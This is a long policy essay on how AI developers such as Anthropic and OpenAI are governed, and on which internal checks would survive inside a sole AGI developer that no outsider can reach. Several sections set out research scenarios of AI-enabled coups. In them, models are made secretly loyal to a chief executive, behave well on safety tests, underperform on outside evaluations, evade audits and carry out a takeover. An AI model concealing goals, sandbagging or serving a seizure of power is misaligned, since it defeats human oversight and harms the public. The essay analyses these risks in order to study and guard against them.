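Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, separates control from profit differently. It is a public benefit corporation with a Long-Term Benefit Trust. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) described the trust as having five independent trustees with experience in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, but they hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of its directors, and eventually a majority.

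| | OpenAI since October 2025 | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the special shares | A nonprofit with a large financial stake | Trustees with no financial interest |
| Power over directors | Appoints and removes them all | Elects some, and later a majority |
| Power over releases | A committee can halt them | None directly |
| Outsiders who can enforce it | Two state attorneys general | Some large shareholders |

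The trustees' separation from the company should make them more independent than OpenAI's overlapping directors, but it also leaves them further from daily decisions. They can influence a release only through the directors they elect. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company and some long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust agreement, but they are also among those the trust may need to restrain.

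McDonnell and Rozenshtein find some encouragement in Denmark, where foundations own many ordinary companies. Studies generally show that these companies perform as well financially as others, often with less risk, and more limited evidence suggests that they do at least as well on social goals. But most of these companies do not need tens of billions of dollars from investors. A trust-controlled AI developer that moves cautiously can also lose investors and researchers to less cautious rivals, as OpenAI nearly lost its staff to Microsoft.

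The trust has not publicly faced a crisis like OpenAI's, so it is hard to say whether its directors could dismiss a popular chief executive. They would have clear legal authority, but so did OpenAI's directors. Any advantage the trust has is more likely to come from employees who joined knowing about it and would accept its decisions, though a charter cannot guarantee that they would.

### Borrowing from independent agencies

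Most proposals for AI developers concentrate on the board. In the Lawfare essay *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) focused on the staff who inform the board, with OpenAI as his main example. OpenAI's Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to take a problem to the company's leaders and the board.

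The chief executive appointed that group, its membership rotated every year, and nothing protected its members from dismissal. If the testers found a danger and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The board could overrule the chief executive, but it relied on people he had chosen for its information. Caputo therefore wanted the board to approve appointments to both groups and protect their members from removal. He also wanted to set aside money for them that did not depend on the company's growth, so that they could stand up to the chief executive without risking their livelihoods.

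He modeled this on agencies such as the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms and which does not depend on Congress for its income. Commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission, another of his models, lost their protection from being fired in *Trump v. Slaughter*. That ruling rests on the president's constitutional powers, which a company's chief executive does not have, so a company can still promise its safety staff secure jobs.

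That promise is hard to enforce. A federal employee with tenure protection can ask a board or a judge to reinstate her. An employee of a private company can sue for breach of contract, but courts usually award money and rarely order reinstatement. A rich company might be willing to pay that money to get rid of a critic. Its directors could also amend the policy or spend the reserved money on something else, unless the charter requires the consent of someone they do not control.

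In 2023, better-protected safety staff would probably have helped inform OpenAI's directors, who had relied on a report by one of their own members. But such staff could not have solved the larger problem, which was that the workforce was ready to leave. Caputo concedes that institutions alone may not be enough and that some external regulation would still be necessary.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein propose that government help strengthen internal checks. Regulators could inspect companies with better structures less often or favor them for contracts, and could appoint one or two directors to learn what is happening inside. They also warn that an impressive structure may lull officials into regulating too little. There is some reason for that worry, since Toffel and Short found that regulators moved their attention away from companies that seemed to be policing themselves.

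### What the law offers a whistleblower

A member of a safety team may want to warn somebody outside the company, whether or not the team's jobs are secure. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the demand after the article appeared. A company can therefore discourage warnings through an ordinary employment contract, and press coverage can make it stop.

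California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees who report dangers at the developers of the largest AI models. It covers those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

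The largest developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and brief its officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the report accuses. If the company punishes an employee for a report, she can sue. Once she shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway.

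This lets insiders bypass their superiors without relying on the chief executive's goodwill. But SB 53 leaves out many people who might see a danger, such as contractors and researchers whose work has nothing to do with safety. Another California law protects any employee who reports illegal conduct to the government, but a company can take a serious risk with a new model without breaking a law. SB 53 also does not protect people who take their concerns to a newspaper. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill in May 2025 that would cover more workers, including contractors, and void agreements that waive their protection.

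Legal protection matters less to AI researchers than to most employees, because another company will often hire them. But a researcher whose wealth consists of unsold shares has a lot to lose even if she finds a new job within a week. Rival companies may also hesitate to hire someone who has reported her colleagues.

### How outsiders reached developers in 2026

The federal government showed in June 2026 that it could take a leading AI model off the market. A presidential order that month set up a "voluntary framework" for showing advanced models to officials before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the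 Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government had created a licensing system in practice. At the government's request, OpenAI had also limited the first release of a new model.

Losing its best products for 19 days probably hurt Anthropic far more than a California fine would have. The order also took effect without a trial. The government therefore still has considerable power over an AI developer that sells to the public and needs government goodwill.

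The government does not always use this power to make companies more careful. In February 2026, after a dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's models, President Trump ordered an end to the company's federal contracts. Fortune reported that OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours. Not For Private Gain has asked whether OpenAI's safety committee reviewed that contract. A government that rewards a company for accepting fewer limits can weaken its internal checks. The Information reported in November that the administration has refused to release information on its testing framework, so the public cannot easily tell whether the framework serves to make companies more careful or to reward them for accepting fewer limits.

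The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used a more familiar power, the subpoena. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models.

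A subpoena gives outsiders the documents that Not For Private Gain could only request, and executives who ignore a subpoena risk a court order. But since *Slaughter*, the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Whether the commission pursues an AI developer now depends partly on whether he wants it to, so a developer on good terms with him may face little risk of enforcement.

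Employees' concerns also reached the press. On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

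The report shows that insiders are still willing to warn outsiders about models the public has never seen, but not that they would refuse to work on such models. In 2023, OpenAI's employees could unite around a simple demand, and they had a job offer elsewhere if it was refused. Staff who disagree about whether to fix a model, withhold it or stop training will find it harder to act together, even if most are worried.

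According to Axios, staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that this would not make a model safe. It would also put the model further from outsiders' reach. Consumer protection law is hard to apply to a product that consumers cannot buy, and an order to withdraw a model has little effect if the company never released it. California requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the companies write these themselves. Reporters and officials would have to rely even more on employees to tell them what such a model was doing, and there may be fewer employees to ask as developers automate their research.

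## What would remain inside a sole AGI developer that no outsider can reach

Officials find it hard to inspect a model that never leaves the company, but for now they can still subpoena its developer's documents. This section instead considers a developer that has AGI when no rival has anything comparable, and where no court, legislature, regulator or newspaper can impose consequences on its leaders for overriding an internal check. No such developer exists, so anyone predicting what would happen inside one has to reason from how each check works today.

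### Four ways to escape enforcement

Outsiders may not know what the developer is doing, or may have no legal authority over it. The developer may also have captured them, so that they serve the leaders they are supposed to restrain, or it may have grown too strong for them to compel.

| Why outsiders do not act | Who can no longer restrain the leaders | Who still can |
|---|---|---|
| They do not know | Reporters, voters, courts, and legislators who wait for complaints | All of them, once an insider talks |
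| They lack legal authority | Courts, prosecutors and regulators | Reporters, customers, and a legislature willing to pass a new law |
| The leaders have captured them | The captured officials, most likely those who answer to the president | Judges hearing private lawsuits, opposition legislators, state officials, reporters |
| They cannot compel a stronger party | Courts, police and eventually the army | Only people whose cooperation the developer still needs |

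An insider can end a program's secrecy in a day by disclosing a document, as Edward Snowden did with the phone records program. If the developer is too powerful for any outsider to compel, an insider can still disclose such a document, but the disclosure might have no consequences.

Outsiders may have more legal authority over a developer's internal use of AI than it seems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. In most of them, "deploy" could cover a company's use of its own model, and some definitions mention internal use explicitly. But someone would have to persuade a court to accept the broad reading, and the proposed texts are not legally binding.

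Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, describes how capture might happen in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He argues that even AGI project leaders who were working against everyone else's interests would tell the president about the project. If they didn't, a whistleblower might alarm the White House into shutting it down. If they had already asked the president to help keep the technology from China, "his first thought when someone whistleblows will be 'Traitor!'" The White House could then help find and discredit leakers. An insider who reported to such a government would be worse off than if officials had ignored her.

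A developer could also use secrecy to become powerful enough to defy outside checks. If AI begins to speed up AI research, a few months of secrecy might produce a large lead in abilities such as hacking and weapons design. A leak in the third month could lead to an effective court order, but if the same leak came a year later, the developer might be powerful enough to ignore the order.

### Using the best models in secret

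Stix and her colleagues, mostly at the safety organization Apollo Research, use "internal deployment" to mean that a developer makes an AI system available only within its own organization. The most advanced systems all begin this way. They expect companies to keep more systems internal, possibly for as long as the systems are used, because the most valuable use of a strong model may be to do the work of the company's own researchers. In April 2025, they wrote that governance of internal deployment "appears absent". California has since required some reporting on it.

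Kokotajlo guessed in the same month that laboratories usually announced a new ability three to nine months after it first appeared. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to lengthen this delay because they would fear public anger, faster competitors and a government shutdown. Only a few dozen people would then judge whether the newest models were trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously.

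His precedent is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Its leaders hid it from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding, but they could not hide it from Soviet spies, so Stalin knew more about it than Congress did. They kept it from Congress even though it employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were building, and an AGI project could manage with far fewer.

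Outside inspectors can examine a developer's internal work if the developer gives them access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used internal data and staff interviews to study how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and state where they depended on the redacted evidence.

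Anthropic concedes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". It plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. A sole developer would have less reason to worry about helping rivals, but also less reason to invite evaluators.

### The checks with no outside penalty

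When no outsider can penalize the developer's leaders for overriding an internal check, they respect it only if their gain from overriding it is smaller than the penalty insiders can impose. That penalty also shrinks once outsiders stop protecting the insiders who resist.

*G* would change as well. A developer without rivals would lose few customers by delaying a model for a month, so its leaders would gain less from skipping a safety test than they would today. They could gain far more by using AGI to take political power. The checks might therefore hold in routine matters but fail when the leaders stand to gain much more.

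| Check | What backs it today | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Safety office with a veto | A charter and agreements that state officials can take to court | Advice, and a delay while the leader replaces whoever objects |
| Board | Corporate law, which tells banks, suppliers and staff whose orders count | A vote that matters if the staff choose to obey it |
| Internal audit | Directors, regulators and lenders who rely on its findings | A search for the errors and thefts that the leader wants found |
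| Tenure protection | Lawsuits for breach of contract | The trouble of replacing an expert |
| Dissent channel | Rules against reprisals, and the risk that an ignored dissenter will leak | Warnings to a leader who wants to hear them |
| Whistleblowing | Legal protection, and reporters and officials who act on reports | Warnings to colleagues, who may then refuse to work |
| Collective refusal | The leader's need for staff, with courts and rival employers making refusal safer | The leader's need for staff |

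Much of a company's structure consists of legal rights, as its board shows. Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in November 2026 for a planned public share sale. The filing gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Other employees will get shares that carry votes only on limited matters.

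Suppose the trust's directors dismissed a chief executive who then refused to leave. Today they could ask a Delaware court to confirm that he no longer runs the company. Without a court, the outcome would depend on whose instructions the staff followed, especially those who control the computers. OpenAI's directors lost a similar contest for the staff's support in 2023, even with courts available.

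A safety office has the same difficulty. Its veto works only if someone else can enforce it against the leader, or if the office controls something the leader needs, such as a key required to run the model. Tenure protection is weaker still, because it is almost entirely a right to appeal to someone above the leader.

Collective refusal by employees would remain more effective than the other internal checks, but it too would weaken. Microsoft had offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, so they could threaten to leave. The staff of a sole AGI developer could find work elsewhere, but not at another company with AGI. By leaving, they would give up more than OpenAI's employees would have, including any influence over how the developer used the technology.

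AI workers have recently turned to outsiders when they wanted to act together. In 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the United States government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development, according to a Korean forum post, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026). The signatures show that many staff share a concern and can find one another. But a petition depends on a government being willing to respond, and signing one takes much less sacrifice than refusing to work.

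### What leaders would keep for their own benefit

A leader who feared no one outside would still want to know if his systems were failing. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters report on KSL. Software screened every action before an agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or over 21,000 actions.

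A second system examined the agents' finished work. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says this system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, of which roughly 50 reached a human reviewer. A developer would want such monitoring even if no law required it, because an agent that deletes data or sabotages a new model harms the developer first.

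But leaders use this monitoring to watch their agents. If an audit team looks for hidden goals in a new model, the chief executive will want to hear that the model is secretly disobeying him, but he won't want the team to tell anyone that it secretly obeys him against the company's rules. The team would use much the same methods for both investigations, and he could fund the first and forbid the second. He could also welcome reports through a dissent channel that a model is unreliable, while punishing reports that his plans are illegitimate.

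The developer's leader could also use AI to monitor his staff. Kokotajlo expects a developer's security team to want AI to watch the network and identify employees who might be leaking. China's discipline inspectors make officials afraid to sound out their colleagues, and a system that reads every message could have the same effect on engineers.

Even the information that leaders want would get worse without outsiders. Before the first atomic test, some Manhattan Project physicists worried that it would ignite the atmosphere, and their colleagues calculated that it would not. Kokotajlo expects similar arguments inside an AGI project, with more speculation and fewer calculations to settle them. He thinks opening the safety case and the models to outside researchers would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower on the problem. The range is little more than a guess, but the leaders of a secret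 project would have fewer people to correct them and good reasons to want to believe they had not been reckless.

### When an order needs one person, or nobody

Fisher's *Liberty by Design* (2025), a short book on AI and democracy, calls employees' ability to refuse, report and resign an "implicit guardrail". It is implicit because no constitution had to create it. Institutions have always needed people and will fail if enough of them leave. Fisher argues that full automation would remove this restraint while leaving the written rules in place.

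In the ten-person refusal game, the restraint weakens before it disappears. When the leader needs seven of the ten, four refusals block his order. If AI does so much of the work that he needs only one, all ten must refuse, so each must rely on all nine colleagues. The figures below are based on the same gains and losses as before, with no tribunal to protect refusers.

| People the leader needs | Refusals needed to block | How likely each colleague must be to refuse before she should join | Chance the order fails if all ten are 80% likely to refuse |
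|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 39% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 7 | 71% | 88% |
| 1 | 10 | 97% | 11% |
| 0 | No number is enough | Refusing never blocks the order | 0% |

The last column assumes that everyone decides independently and feels equally strongly about the order. As the leader needs fewer people to carry out the order, the same ten people, with the same convictions, go from almost certainly blocking it to probably failing.

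Employees' refusal is a weaker check in a larger company if the leader needs only one of them to help. If each of 100 employees is 80% likely to refuse, independently of the others, the chance that all of them refuse is about one in five billion.

The result changes if the leader needs people nobody can replace. When an order requires two particular engineers, either can block it alone, without having to trust anyone else to join. Automation could therefore make a few remaining specialists more powerful for a time, just before it makes them unnecessary. A leader who foresees this has a reason to train a second person for every such job, or to automate those jobs first.

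When an order can be carried out without people, the leader can punish anyone who refuses, whatever their colleagues do. Someone with a strong enough conscience might still resign, but the work would go on. The game leaves out the possibility that the AI systems doing the work might refuse.

### How close Anthropic is to that point

Anthropic publishes more than most developers about AI's role in its coding. According to its securities filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 summarized the filing in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

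Code is only part of research, so the second figure greatly overstates how much more each person achieves. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had reported an eightfold increase in code. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, applied standard economic assumptions to that figure and concluded that coding agents had at least doubled a researcher's output. He noted that some of his colleagues disagreed.

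Claude also "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. To measure this, the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records and sorted them into several hundred types. Claude investigated how each type of task was done, and a separate copy of Claude rated it on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, so the company relied on its own model to assess that model's importance.

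吕 (2026) explains in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* that when Claude has "led" a piece of work, a person set a broad goal, Claude did most of the work, and people supervised it, checked it and made the final decisions. For example, an engineer might give Claude a report of an overnight failure and tell it to fix the problem. Claude then finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, and reruns the failed job. None of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous, and the company admits that the line between leading and collaborating is subjective.

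According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with roughly 80% of the speedup due to AI. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July, though it agreed that the catastrophic risks from them were low.

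The trend is fast. In late 2025, most of the employees Anthropic surveyed said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work to Claude. By June 2026, its co-founder Jack Clark was writing that each Claude might soon build the next "without human involvement" (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026). That would be the bottom row of the table, but Anthropic's published figures are still well short of it.

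They measure the share of work that AI does, but the refusal game depends on how many people must cooperate with a particular order, which no developer publishes. A company could automate a quarter of its research and still need dozens of people to train a model improperly, while a company that had automated less could have a single engineer with enough access to do it.

### Loyal AI in place of human supporters

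Even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a small research organization, argues that AI could end this reliance. If AI can do all these people's jobs and is loyal to one leader, he no longer needs their support and could attempt things they would not help him do.

A coup could begin with an ordinary management decision. In one scenario, a leading AI project trains a system to replace its senior engineers. Some of the engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions as well as illegal ones, but managers say this would slow the work. The chief executive later orders the system to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Nobody notices because few people are left to read the code.

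That generation passes its loyalty on to its successors, which behave well in safety tests. The government and the army eventually buy them, because nothing else is as good and the developer may be the only organization able to vet them. When the chief executive gives the order, military robots carry it out. He doesn't need the whole army to obey him, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when nobody could stop them.

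Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how a leader with sole access to the strongest models could use them to hack military systems or build weapons in secret, without needing to sell anything to the army. The leader could hide how strong the models are by telling them to do badly on outsiders' tests. They think a single leading project makes all of this considerably more likely, although their argument does not depend on there being only one.

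Parts of the argument have some support, since researchers have already trained models that conceal a goal until a trigger appears. But their deception was basic and easy to discover, and Forethought accepts that giving a major model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing would have been very hard in 2025, because the training took so much technical work. The danger grows as AI takes over that work. Forethought also expects strong pressure to make AI follow the law, particularly in armies, so its scenario requires that pressure to fail at least once in a place that matters.

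A leader who plans this still needs human help at the start, and his helpers have reason to worry because, as the report points out, he could replace even his closest allies with AI once in power. Myerson's captains would not fight for a leader who could cheat them after winning, and a chief executive's engineers and security staff are in much the same position. But they can act on this worry only if they recognize the plan while he still needs them. They are less likely to recognize it in time if he keeps the AI's loyalty to him secret or introduces it through a series of small, defensible decisions.

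Hadshar returned to this problem in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. She acknowledged that the strongest objection to her view is that almost everyone, including many people who are powerful now, would lose if a tiny group took control, and so should want to stop it. But she said that events may move too fast for them, that they may not notice what is happening or may be busy with a war or mass unemployment, and that some will be making too much money to object. Courts and elections could continue throughout but have little effect on important decisions.

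In her reply, she explains how resistance could fail, but not how likely it is to fail. People have stopped leaders despite similar obstacles. The Justice Department officials did so in 2004, though probably only because the president feared a public backlash. If no outsider could reach a developer, its staff would have no leverage except their usefulness to it.

### What the developer would still need

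Even a developer with AGI would need chips, electricity, buildings and money. In *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), the French trade publication LeMagIT writes that the risks to Anthropic's stability include its enormous commitments to pay for infrastructure and its dependence on large customers who may leave. According to Anthropic's registration statement, the holders of its non-voting shares are mainly strategic business partners. A partner that supplies computing power can have influence without votes because it could cut off the supply.

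A supplier that can punish the developer's leaders is an outside enforcer, so a developer that depends on one is not really out of reach. This is a strong objection to the premise that no outsider can reach the developer, and especially to the claim that it could become too powerful to compel. Software can improve within weeks, while a chip factory takes years to build, so a developer might automate nearly all of its research and still depend on other companies' factories for a long time. Hadshar accepts that a shortage of computing power might slow someone trying to turn money into AI workers, though she still expects money to buy labor much faster than it does today.

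Suppliers would use their leverage for their own purposes. A chip maker will stop deliveries if the developer fails to pay. It has much less reason to stop them if the chief executive overrules his safety office, and it may never hear that he did. A supplier's threat helps an internal check only if the supplier learns of the override and thinks stopping it is worth losing its best customer.

The state has more leverage. A developer needs police and soldiers to protect its data centers, permission to build and power them, and the government's consent to keep selling its models, as Anthropic found in June 2026. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments might offer energy and better security in exchange for information about internal models, which would keep officials regularly informed about what the developer was doing. The leaders Kokotajlo describes would ask the White House for the same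 protection and get its help in keeping secrets. Which of these happens depends on whether the officials who make the bargain have to account for it to Congress and the courts.

The developer's leaders also need one another. One may run the computers, another the research and a third the relationship with the government, and each may have loyal staff. If the chief executive cannot replace any of them quickly, they can restrain him without outside help, as party elders restrained China's general secretaries in the 1980s. Anthropic's seven co-founders will share control of the company that holds their votes, so a chief executive who lost the others' confidence could not count on those votes. Votes need a court to enforce them, but leaders could still use their control over computers and staff without one.

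AI might weaken this restraint more slowly than it weakens the restraint ordinary employees impose. A leader can replace an engineer with a model, but cannot as easily replace a colleague who controls the passwords, since that colleague can use AI too. Hadshar sketches a scenario in which factions inside AI organizations struggle for power and a handful of people might end up in charge. Until one faction won, each would have good reason to preserve any check on the others, such as a common auditor or a rule that two leaders must approve major changes to a model.

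Such an arrangement would protect the leaders from each other, but it would protect the public only if one of the leaders stood to gain from protecting it. Hurwicz's three guards can agree to split the treasure, and the Doria and Spinola families shared power in Genoa but gave little of it to anyone else.

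## Whether AI systems and shared control could replace outside enforcement

The leaders of a sole AGI developer may keep some checks on one another, but they have little reason to keep any to protect the public. Some researchers hope to build restraints into such a developer early, while courts, legislatures and rival companies can still insist on them. One approach is to make AI systems that refuse improper orders, so that a leader who replaces staff with AI still meets objections. Another is to divide control of the models among parties whose power does not come from the leader.

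### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents able to do any computer task as well as a human expert should be loyal to the people they serve only within the law. Such agents would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to ethics as the standard because people largely agree on where to find the law, elected bodies make much of it, and courts can settle disputes about it.

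They worry most about AI agents in government. A human official who breaks the law may face prosecution or a lawsuit. An AI agent without legal limits, which they call an "AI henchman", has no reason to obey the law except to keep its boss out of trouble. They imagine a prison warden who punishes a prisoner's insult by forging a doctor's note, so that the prisoner goes without medicine and loses some of his sight. The prisoner could sue a human warden for damages. If an AI agent running the prison did the same thing, the civil rights statute would not cover it, because the agent is not a "person". The state might also be immune, which could leave the prisoner with nobody to sue.

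With no outside penalty to deter it, an AI agent has to be restrained by its design. O'Keefe and colleagues would require an AI agent to pass a test of how reliably it follows the law before an agency could use it in a sensitive role. The agents would have legal duties but not the full rights of a legal person, an arrangement that *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) calls the proposal's central innovation.

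In the refusal game, an order that needed no human help would always succeed. Law-following AI systems would make refusal possible again, and they would not have to guess what their colleagues will do. Suppose the leader needs only one of ten workers to comply, and each is 80% likely to refuse. If the workers are people who decide independently, all ten refuse about 11% of the time. If they are copies of one model that always respond alike, all ten refuse 80% of the time. But a single change to the model would be enough to make all ten comply. The leader can also reword the order and try again, and Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups acknowledges that it may be fundamentally difficult to make AI systems withstand determined attempts to get around their rules.

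### Who decides what the law is

An AI that refuses illegal orders has to identify which orders are illegal. AI systems are getting better at reading the law. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored no higher than a B on law school exams in 2022, while the company's o3 model received several A+ grades in 2025. It is harder to decide whose interpretation an AI should follow when lawyers disagree.

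O'Keefe and colleagues warn that an AI agent relying on its own judgment may reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. It could instead predict what a court would decide, but many of the rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to reach a court. The prediction would also have to ignore the chance that somebody bribes the judges. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, suggested on the podcast AXRP that an AI could predict how the Supreme Court would rule if the justices were acting in good faith. Otherwise, he said, an AI with evidence that the justices wanted a coup would help with it.

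The president can also issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Office of Legal Counsel. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require government AI to refuse to follow these interpretations. The answer could matter a great deal in a case like Stellar Wind, the secret surveillance program. John Yoo had written opinions concluding that the program was lawful, so an AI that treated the office's opinions as binding would have run it without objection. Goldsmith and Comey objected because they reexamined the law themselves.

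If no court could reach a sole AGI developer, its AI might still predict how judges would have ruled, but no judge could correct its mistakes or rule on new questions. A leader who controlled the legislature could have the law changed, and a law-following AI would follow the new law. Even a working court could become too powerful, since one judge's ruling might change the behavior of every law-following AI at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such cases to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country.

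Very strict obedience also has drawbacks. The workshop's participants worried that automatic compliance would give full effect to rarely enforced rules, in ways lawmakers never intended. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that the United States was founded by breaking British law. Davidson agreed that this was a real problem. He said that when a country automates its army, it settles which side the army will take in a constitutional crisis, even if nobody has thought about it.

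### Rules against helping with a takeover

Some steps toward seizing power may break no law. Forethought's report gives the example of making a model secretly loyal to one person, and it therefore proposes more specific rules. AI systems should refuse to help anyone evade a developer's security or insert a secret loyalty. No one person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, and armed forces should use systems from several independent developers. Government AI should not serve a party's interests.

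A company can put such rules into a model specification, which describes how its AI should behave and which it trains the AI to follow. If the company publishes the specification, outsiders can compare the AI's behavior with it. But the company can also rewrite the specification, while a statute is harder to pass or undo.

A contract lies somewhere between the two. Forethought points out that a government cannot change a supplier's terms by itself. It can change suppliers, though, as the Pentagon did when it turned from Anthropic to OpenAI. A government that depended on a sole AGI developer could not switch. The developer's terms would then restrain the government better, but the government would find it harder to impose its own.

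Rules like these are hardest to apply inside the developer, where researchers have good reasons to do things that look suspicious. For example, to test whether an audit can find a secret loyalty, a researcher may first have to create an AI that has one. Forethought suggests allowing such work but recording and reviewing it, or having the AI refuse until several people have approved it.

### How far audits can be trusted

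An alignment audit investigates whether a model has hidden goals. In one experiment, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, auditors succeeded only if they had access to the training data and to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. A team that could only question the model failed, and most outside auditors have no more access than that. The 2026 position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties that this kind of questioning does not detect.

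Questioning also reveals less when a model knows it is being tested. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cited early evidence that models can tell tests from real use. It warned that such a model might deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities or conceal its real goals. The project could then judge a dangerous model safe and give it wider permissions.

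If a model recognizes that it is being tested, its good behavior is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, though it is not necessarily hiding anything. Similarly, an inspector learns little from a clean factory if the owner knew she was coming. An audit deserves more trust if the auditors also examine the weights, the training data, the code and the records of who changed what. But the developer supplies all of that material and can withhold it.

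A sole AGI developer would be even harder to audit. Forethought expects it to know far more than anyone else about creating and detecting secret loyalties, so outsiders could not check its work. The developer would probably use its own AI for the audit, and that AI might share the loyalty it was supposed to find. Davidson told AXRP that if there were two developers, they could audit each other's models, and one company's AI could have the power to shut down a robot that the other's was controlling.

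Davidson also proposed that developers deposit copies of their weights in a safe place outside the company, where auditors could test them years later with better techniques. A digital fingerprint would show whether the copy matched the model in use. Because a leader could not destroy this evidence, it could deter him in the same way as the later trials in Dragu and Polborn's model, unless he expected to stay in power forever.

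### Whoever controls training controls the guard

The central objection to relying on AI as a guard is that its refusals come from its training, so whoever controls the training can remove them. When an engineer refuses an order, the leader has to persuade her, replace her or do without her, and her colleagues may notice. With an AI, he could avoid all this by retraining the model or keeping a version that never refuses. The internal cost of override, *L*, would shrink to little more than computing time, and there might be nobody to report what he had done.

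Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) points out that somebody must decide what rules an AGI follows and have the authority to change them. By default, this would be the developer's governing board. In a private company, the chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it, or start ignoring it once he had AGI. Even an AGI that followed its rules perfectly would therefore not protect against someone who could change them.

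A developer could train the model to resist any change to its rules, which would protect good rules from a bad leader. But the model would then resist anyone's attempt to fix a bad rule, and nobody knows how to write AGI rules that will never need correcting.

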